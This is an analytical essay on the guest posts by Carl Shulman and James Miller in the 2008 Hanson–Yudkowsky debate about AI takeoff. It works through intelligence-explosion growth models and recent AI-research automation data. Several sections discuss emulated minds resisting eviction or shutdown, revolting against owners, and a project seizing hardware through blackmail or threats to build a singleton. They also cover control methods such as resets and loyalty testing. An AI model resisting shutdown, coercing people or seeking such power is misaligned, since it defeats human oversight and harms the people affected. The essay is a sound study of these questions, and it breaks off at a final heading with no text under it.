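# Carl Shulman's and James Miller's Guest Posts in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky Debate on AI Takeoff

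## The 2008 debate and the scenario the guest posts answered

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about what would happen once somebody built machines as capable as people. Both expected an enormous change, but they disagreed about whether one project could improve its machine so fast that it outran everybody else. Carl Shulman, in two guest posts, and James Miller, in one, responded to a scenario of Hanson's in which the first human-level machines are copies of human brains, running as software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the collected posts as an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

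Hanson, who taught economics at George Mason University after nine years as a computer researcher, drew mainly on the economics of growth. Yudkowsky worked on how to build an AI whose values people could trust. Miller had taught economics at Smith College since 1996 and had a law degree and a doctorate. He spoke at the 2008 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of superhuman machines. Shulman later wrote about brain emulation as a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute.

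### What the two debaters disagreed about

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good at improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. An investor would need some reason to think this could work, and the nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, and it used its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued instead that most of the thinking behind a better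 mouse goes on inside an engineer's brain, which Engelbart could not rewrite. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking, he argued, would also improve its ability to make further improvements.

On 18 November Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

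That event has two parts. A hard takeoff, or "foom", is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman capability that is too fast for outsiders to respond to. A local takeoff is one in which a single project pulls far ahead of all others. Hanson thought history gave reason to watch for a shift, within the next century and over only a few years, to world growth a hundred to a thousand times faster than today's, but he doubted that any one project would keep the gains. The extreme outcome of a local takeoff is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A superintelligent machine that shares power with nobody would be a singleton, and so would a federated world government with its own army. The term applies whether the arrangement is good or bad.

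Hanson argued against locality on the grounds that innovations leak to others. Early humans displaced their rivals completely because one species has almost no way to pass a useful gene to another. But when farming spread, by the figures Hanson cited for Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers supplied only 20 to 50% of the later population, and locals who picked up the new methods supplied the rest. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe. Three transitions are a small sample, and in 2013 Hanson called the lesson he drew from them useful but weak. Yudkowsky objected that a leak helps only those who can use what leaks. A farmer can copy a neighbour's plough, but a person cannot install a better algorithm for the cerebral cortex. Even if many AIs traded such improvements among themselves, people would gain nothing.

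### Hanson's scenario, step by step

On 22 November Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom", a long description of brain emulation, the route to human-level AI that he said he understood best. A brain emulation is software that simulates a particular person's brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Hanson called it a "bot" in the post and suggested "em" in the comments, and "em" became the usual term.

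In Hanson's scenario, an emulation that costs more to run than a human worker's wage, after allowing for its speed, has little direct use, but exclusive rights to make one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson thought a project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but that nobody able to direct a trillion would believe the people asking for it. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than $1 billion. If the prize is $10 trillion, a 1% chance at it is worth $100 billion, so an investor who expects to keep a hundredth of the prize would break even on a $1 billion attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, it would take 69 attempts to have about an even chance of at least one success. Hanson expected most projects to run out of money within a decade and leave behind a record of what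 not to try.

Eventually one group produces a clearly sane and cooperative emulation, which is very expensive because the group has bought as much accuracy as it could afford. Hanson saw no way for the first project to be much more than a year ahead of its nearest rival. News of a success would draw huge investment into the race. He also could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he expected rivals to be working along similar lines already. If there were many, he conceded, the others would have to retool before they could copy the winner. The one-year figure depends heavily on that guess about the number of methods, and Hanson gave no data for it.

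Engineers then make the emulation cheaper by leaving out some detail, checking that the emulated person is still sane, and leaving out some more. Hanson expected the first several factors of ten in savings to come easily. After that, he expected gains to be hard to find and to come mostly from many small improvements.

A project starts selling emulations as soon as the cost of running one falls well below the wages of some profession whose members are available for scanning. Selling risks leaks, but the revenue is too large to refuse. Customers take months or years to arrive because regulators have to approve the product and firms have to reorganise around it. Meanwhile, another project can take the lead. The group with the first accurate emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell may not be the first to reach very low costs, where the largest revenues are.

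In Hanson's scenario, then, nobody takes over the world. The leader earns trillions, and a leading nation might come to dominate as Britain once did, but self-interest still discourages the powerful from destroying potential trading partners. Growth speeds up across the whole economy, which emulations and their owners soon dominate. Hanson said this conclusion holds "in the absence of a strong world government or a powerful cartel". The condition about cartels is important because a firm that can copy its workers may find it unusually easy to form one.

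The scenario also draws on a 1994 essay by Hanson, in which cheap copying drives an emulation's wage down to subsistence level, just enough to cover the hardware it runs on. When readers of the 2008 post raised the subject of slavery, Hanson added a passage saying that emulations might be illegal, or slaves, or free minds who rent their bodies and face "eviction" if they cannot pay.

### Three guest posts in two days

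Shulman immediately objected in the comments. He wrote that a project could choose loyal experts as templates, the scanned and trained minds from which many identical emulations are copied, and so form a cartel of unprecedented size and cohesion. Hanson said Shulman's comments read like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found the claims remotely plausible. Miller, a social scientist, replied that he did.

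Both men also wrote posts dated 22 November, like Hanson's. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", chapter 16 of the ebook, Shulman argued that the leading project would set its emulations to work on emulation software instead of selling them. In "Billion Dollar Bots", chapter 17, Miller supposed that the first emulation is slow and very expensive, and that governments race to develop the cheaper ones everyone expects. In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson protested that he could not win "a word war of attrition" and challenged Shulman to submit a clear, concise summary of his key argument. In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", chapter 19, which appeared on 23 November, Shulman instead discussed whether obsolete emulations would resist being replaced. Hanson answered it the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", and on 29 November he quoted Shulman again in "Total Tech Wars", a post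 on the danger of treating new technologies as wars.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook reprints the posts with minor corrections but omits almost all comments except those by the four contributors. It shortens some of the comments it keeps and links to the full threads. Even so, "Emulations Go Foom" takes up five pages and its comments about fourteen. Yudkowsky replies to readers named Cameron and de Blanc whose comments are missing, and Hanson's passage on legal status answers complaints that no longer appear. The ebook also omits a reader's argument that information technology favours whoever moves first, through trade secrets and customers who cannot easily switch. Chapter 19 has no comments, so Hanson's separate reply is the only criticism of Shulman's second post in the ebook.

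### Why emulation was an odd test case

Yudkowsky commented under Hanson's post that Shulman had "said much of what needed saying". But emulations were not the kind of AI he was worried about. He put them in the "modified-human family", with the usual human virtues and troubles, including resentment of exploitation and the risk that copies of one person would all go mad in the same way. He thought Hanson had described people in silicon instead of carbon, and a world that was more of the same but faster. He did not consider this an intelligence explosion, because nobody in it redesigned a mind.

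He did think that Hanson had tacitly assumed redesign. He asked how engineers could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding how it works, and argued that if they understood it that well, they could surely make it smarter too. Hanson replied that the easy savings were relative to a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary. This is a reasonable answer for the early savings, because engineers can discover by trial that a detail is unnecessary without knowing what the rest does, but it doesn't establish how many factors of ten such trimming would save.

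Yudkowsky was alarmed by an emulation scenario of his own, in which molecular manufacturing came first. Computers might then be so powerful that the earliest useful emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, and a one-day lead would be worth almost three years of work. If emulations instead arrived while computers were still slow, and ran at a hundredth of human speed, the first owner would gain no special advantage.

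This made emulation a lopsided test of the larger dispute. Hanson liked the case because emulated people behave like people, so ordinary economics should apply to them. Yudkowsky complained in December that nobody in Hanson's models ever enlarged or redesigned the emulated brains. If Shulman could show that one project might take over the world using only copied and sped-up humans, he would weaken Hanson's position on Hanson's own assumptions, whereas failing to show it would leave Yudkowsky's argument about self-rewriting AI intact.

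Neither side followed the test through. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, written in January 2013 and printed as chapter 61 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook, quotes Hanson's emulation scenario at length and reports the molecular-manufacturing variant, but names neither Shulman nor Miller. Hanson does not name them in his closing posts of December 2008 or in his later summaries of 2011 and 2013 either. He came closest to answering them on 7 December, when he wrote that emulations would not exterminate humans because doing so would threaten the institutions that keep peace among emulations, a point that bears on the worry behind Shulman's second post. The argument of Shulman's first post, about emulated researchers improving their own software, goes unanswered in all of these texts. By then the debate had moved to whether AI depends on a few deep insights or on a large amount of accumulated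 knowledge, and people who know the debate only from the summaries will miss what the guests contributed.

### What became of the shared assumption

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that there were two feasible routes to machine intelligence, writing it by hand and emulating brains. Hanson thought emulation would probably come first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured writing it by hand. The AI systems that now converse, write software and do research came from a third route, training neural networks on very large amounts of data. People write the training procedure but very little of the knowledge. Emulation could still arrive within Hanson's range, about 2028 to 2068, but he was wrong to expect it first.

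Nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the field into neural dynamics, which concerns the activity of neurons; connectomics, which reconstructs the brain's structure; and computational neuroscience, which simulates brains on computers. An emulation needs all three. Connectomics alone is far from human scale. The wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain that researchers published in 2024 covers about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion.

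The delay matters because, in Hanson's scenario, how smoothly the change goes depends on which technology is ready last. In "Total Tech Wars" he wrote that it could go fairly gently if scanning and cell modelling were ready well before computers were cheap enough, since emulations would then displace workers gradually as hardware costs fell. If the last modelling breakthrough came when the hardware for an emulation already cost far less than a human wage, the group that made it could suddenly gain enormous wealth. Each year that computing gets cheaper while the brain models remain unfinished therefore makes an eventual transition to emulations more abrupt.

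## Shulman's first post: emulated researchers who improve their own software

Hanson expected the leading project to sell its emulations once they cost less than the workers they replaced. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" (2008), Carl Shulman argued that the project would do better to use them for its own research. It could scan its own engineers, who would know more than anyone else about emulation design, and running another copy of an engineer would then cost less than hiring one. If a copy lacked a skill, the project could run it at high speed until it learned the skill, then duplicate it. Computing hardware would replace skilled people as the scarce input to research.

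### The argument in four steps

Shulman summed up his case roughly as follows:

1. When emulations first become cheap enough to do skilled work such as emulation design, a few thousand human researchers are still making substantial progress. That is how they got the cost down.
2. A large share of the hardware then in existence would run a research workforce orders of magnitude larger than the human one, and better on average.
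3. Better emulation software multiplies the output of that workforce, and the gain grows with the hardware base. On a small base, diminishing returns may use up each gain. On a large one, positive feedback causes an intelligence explosion.
4. A project could plausibly obtain that much hardware, through nationalisation or by its own efforts.

He put the third step into symbols. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people or emulations have spent on improving emulation design. The hardware base, *h*, is the quantity of computing hardware the project can use, and he treated it as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. It depends on *s*, because what the researchers learn makes emulations cheaper to run. At any moment *h·e(s)* researchers are at work, so knowledge grows at the rate

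ds/dt = h · e(s)

### Where the hardware would come from

A government that backed the project could give it a large part of the country's server farms. Shulman expected these to run many millions of copies at normal human speed immediately. He thought governments would use national security law to seize the technology from a private firm once they knew of it, and that it was absurd to expect them to leave the firm alone.

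If a firm escaped notice, its emulations could produce music, books and computer games of extraordinary quality. The firm would sell these works online through a company it had bought, without mentioning who made them. The emulations would never leave the project's own machines, so customers could not steal them. The firm could also anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with access to server farms. It would prove its success by responding quickly, for instance by returning a complex original text the moment they asked for it. Shulman listed lavish promises, blackmail, threats and persuasion as ways to win them over.

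Invented but plausible numbers show how much these routes differ. Suppose 5,000 people took ten years to reach the first cost-effective emulation, so that *s* starts at 50,000 researcher-years. A firm running 50,000 copies could repeat that effort in one year, and a government running five million could repeat it in under four days. If a copy costs $100,000 a year, close to a skilled wage, the firm needs $5 billion of computing a year and the government needs $500 billion. Shulman's "many millions of copies" therefore requires either an enormous number of server farms or emulations that are already far cheaper than the people they replace.

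### What the formula implies

Let *x* be knowledge and *e(x)* be efficiency, each divided by its starting value. Shulman's equation becomes dx/dt = *k·e(x)*, where *k* is 1 per year for the firm and 100 per year for the government. The outcome depends on how efficiency changes as knowledge grows.

| Efficiency | Growth | k = 1 per year | k = 100 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = √x | slowing | 1.5 times the start after a year | 51 times the start after a year |
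| e = x | steady | doubles every 8.3 months | doubles every 2.5 days |
| e = x² | explosive | diverges after 1 year | diverges after 3.65 days |

In the last row, the formula gives infinite efficiency at a finite date, but in practice some physical limit would constrain the growth before then.

In all three solutions *k* appears only multiplied by time, so a hundred times the hardware produces the same growth in a hundredth of the time. More hardware doesn't turn slowing growth into explosive growth. If *e* equals *x* raised to some power, growth slows when the power is below 1, is steady when it is 1, and explodes when it is above 1.

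Shulman wrote that steady doubling would need "a very specific function of *s*", and a different function for each value of *h*. He added that improvement would slow to a crawl with much less hardware and explode immediately with ten times more. This is right if steady doubling means doubling on a particular schedule, such as once a year, but wrong as a claim about whether growth speeds up or slows down.

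His third step looks more plausible once the equation includes human researchers again. If *L* people work alongside the emulations, knowledge grows at *L + h·e(s)*. While *h* is small, the people do nearly all the research, so more efficient emulations barely change the total. The feedback becomes significant when *h* is large enough for the emulations to do most of the work. The absolute speed of growth also matters to everyone outside the project. In the table, slowing growth on the government's hardware stays ahead of explosive growth on the firm's hardware for the first ten months.

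The formula also assumes that a hundred times as many researchers learn a hundred times as much in a year, but they would duplicate some of one another's work. If useful output rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, *e = x* would give slowing growth, and steady growth would require *e = x²*. Emulations could avoid some of this duplication by running faster instead of in greater numbers, since one researcher thinking a hundred times faster would not repeat their own work.

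Hanson expected several factors of ten in easy savings, followed by much harder going. Suppose that *e = x* holds until emulations are a thousand times cheaper and that improvement then stops. The government's project reaches that limit in 25 days and the firm in almost seven years. Such a ceiling limits the total improvement but does little to slow the project before then. It would hurt Shulman's argument more if human engineers used up the easy savings before emulations became cheaper than people, because the feedback would then start where the curve is already flat. His first step partly answers this, since a staff that has just reached that point must have been making progress recently. But recent progress doesn't show how the curve bends over the next tenfold increase in knowledge.

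### Could a rival keep up?

Hanson replied that the post "represents a basic economic confusion". He argued that profits from emulations are wealth, and anyone with wealth can pay for research, so being good at making emulations need not make a firm good at making cheaper ones. Yudkowsky answered that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research done, and Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

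Suppose a copy costs $50,000 a year to run and customers would rent it for $150,000. A project that keeps the copy for research gives up $150,000, the same amount a rival would pay for that work. Yudkowsky said that the leader gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail and this advantage snowballs". Hanson answered that if buying wholesale from yourself helped that much, firms would form large cooperatives to do it, whereas real conglomerates usually become more efficient when they break up.

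That reply assumes the project could rent out the copy. Hanson expected customers to take months or years to arrive, and until they do, the project gives up little by using its emulations for its own work. Shulman added that selling the technology could destroy its value, because intellectual property is insecure and a firm that sells early may lose its monopoly. A firm that waits and improves its product has a much more valuable asset. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies already keep their source code private and sell services instead.

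James Miller separately objected that a firm with a cost-effective design has no financial advantage over a firm without one if investors expect the second firm to make a profit in the long run, because it can then borrow all the money it wants. Shulman answered that lenders need secure contracts and property rights, and that a firm looking for money might attract the attention of a government, which could seize it. If a project achieved an intelligence explosion, its lenders could no longer enforce repayment in court and would have to trust it to repay them.

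Miller came closer to describing how AI companies have paid for their hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that investors' expectations finance the leading labs' budgets more than current revenue does. But even with the money Miller's argument gives it, firm B lacks the design. At the crossover, lacking the design hardly matters because human and emulated researchers cost the same, although B may struggle to find enough experts. Once A has made its emulations ten times cheaper, it gets ten researchers for what B pays for one.

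B could catch up if the design leaked. Hanson, in a comment under Yudkowsky's next post, said the key question was what barriers would stop innovations from spreading as they had among humans. Yudkowsky's usual answer, that people cannot install a better brain algorithm, is weaker here because a rival emulation project could use stolen software at once. A theft would eliminate the leader's advantage in knowledge, but a thief with a hundredth of the hardware would still improve a hundred times more slowly.

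Without a leak, the value of a lead depends on both the hardware and the curve. If two projects have equal hardware and *e = x*, a year's lead at *k* = 1 makes the leader 2.7 times as efficient as its rival, and a week's lead at *k* = 100 makes it 6.8 times as efficient. Both ratios last as long as the growth does. If *e = √x*, a week's lead at *k* = 100 makes the leader twice as efficient on the day the rival starts, but only 2% more efficient a year later. If *e = x²*, the leader reaches whatever limit applies before the rival begins. Hanson's estimate that the first project would be at most about a year ahead is therefore reassuring only if hardware is scarce or returns diminish.

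### Late software and spare hardware

At a philosophy and computing conference in Munich, Shulman and the researcher Anders Sandberg gave a talk about how large *k* would be on the first day. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010), examined the common argument that cheap hardware will soon bring human-level AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarised the talk the next day. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. But if software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving until the missing ideas are found, and the first human-level AI can then run as many copies at once. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

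He also applied this to emulations, for the case where neuroscience was the bottleneck. This gives a reason, missing from Shulman's post, why emulations might cost far less than human wages as soon as they work.

Trained AI models have spare hardware for the further reason that training a model takes much more computing power than running a copy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that a frontier model's training hardware could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. So even if training a model strains its makers' budget, they have enough hardware to run a huge workforce of copies once training ends. A brain emulation has no comparable training run, because the scanned person did the learning.

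### Measuring the exponent

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the general problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He argued from the evolution of human brains that these returns need not diminish steeply, but he had no measured value to put into a formula.

In Forethought's paper, Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In Shulman's notation, if *e* is *x* raised to a power, *r* is that power, and the threshold for an explosion is again 1. Their example is an AI that writes one research paper a month and doubles its efficiency after two papers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2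 months, then 1.5, and so on, and efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after 8 months.

Past data give central estimates of *r* of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4. They lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed, because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments. Even a value below 1 allows a burst of progress. At 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year before slowing down.

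The main weakness in applying Shulman's equation to trained models is that he gave all the hardware to researchers and none to experiments that test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They calculated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from estimates of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is above 1 if labour can readily replace computing power and near 0 if each is useless without the other. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power and about 0 when they counted experiments close to the size of the largest current models. An explosion is possible under the first estimate, but under the second it requires that ideas get easier to find as they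 accumulate, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which case is real, because they had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every firm's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Emulation projects would probably have less of a problem, because the main test of a trimmed emulation is to run it and see whether the person is still sane, and that test costs less as emulations become cheaper to run.

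Trained models also differ from emulations in what they can do at the start. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do some essential tasks, the rest of the work has to wait for the people doing them. If it takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same hardware has to be divided among more tasks. An emulated engineer could do any research task the original could do at a computer, so Shulman's argument needed only efficiency to improve quickly.

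Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency for current AI at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) by comparing how fast the computing needed for a fixed task falls with how fast lab staff grows. The estimated return on capability is 3.45. In 49% of simulations both returns exceed 1, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. In the worked example, growth with an exponent of 1.07 would diverge after about 14 years at *k* = 1 and after 52 days at *k* = 100. Near the threshold, therefore, the amount of hardware matters more to people living through the change than the fact that growth is technically explosive.

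### AI doing AI research in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback already sustains itself. They calculate that it would if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks, made AI research 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that its models made them four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, so a fourfold increase comes to only 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high.

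That 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, and the rest of their evidence points to a higher figure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is close to what Shulman expected a leading project to do with its emulations, except that OpenAI also sells its models.

Better research decisions would ease the shortage of computing for experiments. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, is based on the idea that a model with good taste picks the right experiment and so learns more from less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released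 in 2025. In their pessimistic case, Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at learning from small experiments. If AI becomes better at it, fixed hardware will hold research back less than that case implies.

Models do less well at judging whole research proposals. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (2026), they judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, choosing one from each pair. The best model in the original test agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. An emulation project could get that judgement by scanning someone who has it.

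## Shulman's second post: would obsolete copies accept being switched off?

In his first post, Shulman supposed that the leading project would keep its emulations for research. In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" he granted Hanson's alternative, in which many firms scan many people and sell the copies in a competitive market. He then asked what millions of identical workers would do when their shared skill became obsolete, and why they would let humans keep owning the economy.

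### Alice, Bob and the rent

Shulman started from Hanson's prediction that copying drives wages down to subsistence. An emulation with savings can invest them, but only at the return any other investor gets. An emulation without savings loses its hardware if it can't keep earning the rent.

At subsistence wages, a small difference in productivity between templates can determine which survives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy of an old template does $100 worth of work a day and a copy of a new one does $105. The new copies can pay up to $105 a day for hardware. As their number grows, they bid the rent above $100, which the old copies cannot afford. The 5% advantage therefore eliminates the old copies, provided the new ones can do all the old ones' work.

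Shulman expected training to cause this repeatedly. A worker at subsistence can't spare thousands of hours to study, so an investor pays to train one copy. The trained copy's duplicates then repay the loan with interest and displace everyone who did not take the course.

In Shulman's example, millions of programmers live on one of Google's server farms, all copies of a template named Alice who specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and new emulations called Bobs, who specialise in that language, do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which Shulman called "the genocide of a tightly knit group of millions". He asked whether they would go peacefully or use politics and violence to get some capital. Many other emulations expect the same fate and might join them.

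The argument that this threatens human owners rests on two further premises. First, investors capture the gains from better workers because they can choose among many people to scan, emulations to train and tenants for their hardware, so even the most productive emulations stay poor. Second, the power to revolt depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal title. Shulman concluded that emulations will probably expropriate the owners unless somebody has a reliable way to make them obey, even when obeying would end their existence. But he argued that if such control is feasible, a project could also use controlled emulations to create a singleton.

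As evidence that wealth invites attack, Shulman had said in an earlier comment that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved the expropriation and murder of an unusually prosperous minority. He did not say what share of prosperous minorities were attacked, which is the figure needed to estimate the danger to human owners.

### Testing, saved states and quarrelling twins

Shulman had already described what strong control might look like in a comment under *Emulations Go Foom*. He imagined a government that scans only able, expert and loyal people. It tests copies of them exhaustively, some to destruction, and examines their software directly. It regularly replaces working copies with fresh ones from saved data, and earlier versions check whether learning has changed anyone's values. Some copies operate military robots, others monitor the human population, and others do research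 at up to a million times human speed.

Hanson doubted that copies would stick together. He wrote that profit-seeking projects will choose people for sanity and earning power, and that such people are unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He asked, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He also thought it would take time to learn how to modify human nature. Shulman answered that returning emulations to saved states requires no such knowledge. He added that even a chief executive who cared only about profit might scan close friends and relatives, because emulations that could act as a cartel would earn more.

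Twins who quarrel have had years of separate experience, while a copy that is reset every morning has had only a few hours, so the comparison with twins fits better for copies that run long enough to learn a specialty. A project can keep its copies alike by resetting them, but each reset erases what they have learned since the last save.

### "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap"

Hanson's reply of 24 November began with history. People with an ordinary range of personalities, living in poor cultures that supported it, have accepted mass slavery, the killing of unproductive slaves and old people, and the starvation of the poor. Most of those cultures were not totalitarian. He thought that modern horror at such things was a luxury of being rich. Owners might have to promise obsolete emulations a retirement, perhaps an immortal one in a cheap, slow virtual reality, but a culture that avoided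 such promises and had few revolts would have a competitive advantage. He listed six ways of preventing revolt without slavery:

1. Build tracking devices into the hardware, like those that locate stolen cars, so that owners can disable a body due for repossession.
2. Introduce better versions gradually, so that rebels have no obvious moment to act together.
3. Avoid housing copies that will become obsolete at similar times near one another.
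4. Prefer groups of copies trained in several ways, so that one obsolete skill does not end the whole group.
5. Train emulations with no history of revolt, even in simulated situations where they could have revolted.
6. Let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and switch it off.

The historical cases do not quite match the Alices, who are highly skilled and live in an economy where emulations do nearly all the work, perhaps including policing. Spreading the copies out and varying their training addresses the risk of a joint revolt more directly, because it makes one harder to organise and gives fewer copies a reason to join.

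Shulman agreed that methods like these could sustain many kinds of society, including Hanson's, but argued that Hanson's scenario implied powerful methods of control. He asked Hanson for the probability that a secret government project, run on Stalinist lines and with a six-month lead, could use them to establish a global singleton. Hanson gave no number, but replied that repossessing bodies, as lenders repossess cars, and checking for a peaceful work history, as employers do now, did not "seem remotely sufficient to induce a totalitarian world regime". He added that if Shulman had a detailed model of how such a regime arises, he needed to convince people of it. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it.

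Hanson's summary made his own measures sound milder than they were. His fifth measure was to put copies of a candidate through a thousand staged rebellions, which is very close to Shulman's loyalty testing and goes well beyond the reference checks an ordinary employer can do.

The comments ended with Shulman and Hanson disagreeing about who would want this future. Shulman suggested that selfish people bargaining today would prefer to avoid it. Hanson replied that if the emulations could join the bargain, they would choose a short life over none. He added that anyone alive now who could save some capital would gain enormously from unrestrained growth. But savers would gain only if they kept their capital, and whether they would was the point in dispute.

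### From repossession to conquest

Hanson was right that the argument lacked steps. To switch off the Alices, Google needs them not to resist, and it can call on courts, police and other emulations if they do. Thousands of owners can each have the power to switch off their own emulations and nobody else's. A conquest would require emulations to coerce other people on command, which is more than accepting their own shutdown.

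One authority would also have to command them all. If a thousand firms each control their own emulations, the firms can hold one another in check. To conquer the others, an authority would need a large share of the world's hardware, since rivals can run equally obedient emulations on the rest, and enough lead time to act before those rivals do. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person could do 500 years of work in six months, although factories and vehicles would still move at ordinary speed.

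A government that nationalised the leading project, as Shulman's first post predicted, could supply both the hardware and the command. Hanson thought the first project's lead would be at most about a year, which leaves room for the six-month lead. So Shulman's literal claim, that a singleton would be feasible, looks sound. But Hanson's world is also consistent, because owners could have enough control to evict their tenants even if no single project had the lead, hardware and command to conquer anyone.

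### Copies that do not mind deletion

Shulman later set out part of his model in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He argued that competition would favour emulations that willingly accept deletion, and defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save its members' states regularly and find the moment when each was most productive. For every short task, it would run a fresh copy from that moment and then delete the copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would refuse to do this, and more productive rivals would outbid them for hardware.

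Shulman did not think willing people would be hard to find. Some believe they survive if somebody psychologically continuous with them does. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. As Shulman noted, the question was about a successor, not a copy living alongside the original. Other people might be willing because they value a cause above their own lives, as soldiers do.

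This only partly solves the problem of eviction. An Alice who would die for the other Alices has no reason to accept the end of all of them, and she now belongs to a group that is very good at acting together. She would accept being switched off only if the group shared some other aim, such as the good of a country. The paper also weakens a premise of the 2008 post. A superorganism could limit its own copying, keep its wages above subsistence and take the profit itself, so investors would no longer collect nearly all the gains.

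Shulman imagined a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who cared about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would lose copies that it could replace after rebuilding its hardware. At home, a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies from one saved state, perhaps assigning one copy to watch each resident. It could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

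Shulman also saw a possible remedy in using copies as treaty inspectors. Two governments that distrust each other could agree to ban a dangerous technology and send joint inspection teams containing copies from both sides. The inspectors would send only short, public messages and then return to their saved states, so neither side would learn the other's secrets. Enough such treaties would create a singleton without conquest, and it could restrain competition that might otherwise strip emulations of everything people value.

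Hanson criticised the paper in an October 2011 Overcoming Bias post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that successful organisms and organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of a brain are more united than a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. He argued that when parts adapt to different circumstances, their values drift apart, and finding and correcting the drift may take a lot of resources. If everyone is a short-lived copy of one central emulation, that emulation has to be reasonably good at everything and may be worse at each job than a specialist. He thought Shulman had shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's.

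He also argued that property rights and contracts provide most of the gains more easily. An emulation can agree, before anyone copies it, that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay. Every copy then remembers having agreed. But an Alice who can no longer pay has a strong reason to break the agreement, so somebody still has to enforce it. Hanson's argument about scale is more persuasive, at least against the idea that one superorganism would spread across the world through trade. It is weaker against a government that begins with a single loyal template and will accept lower productivity in return for obedience.

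### Retirement in *The Age of Em*

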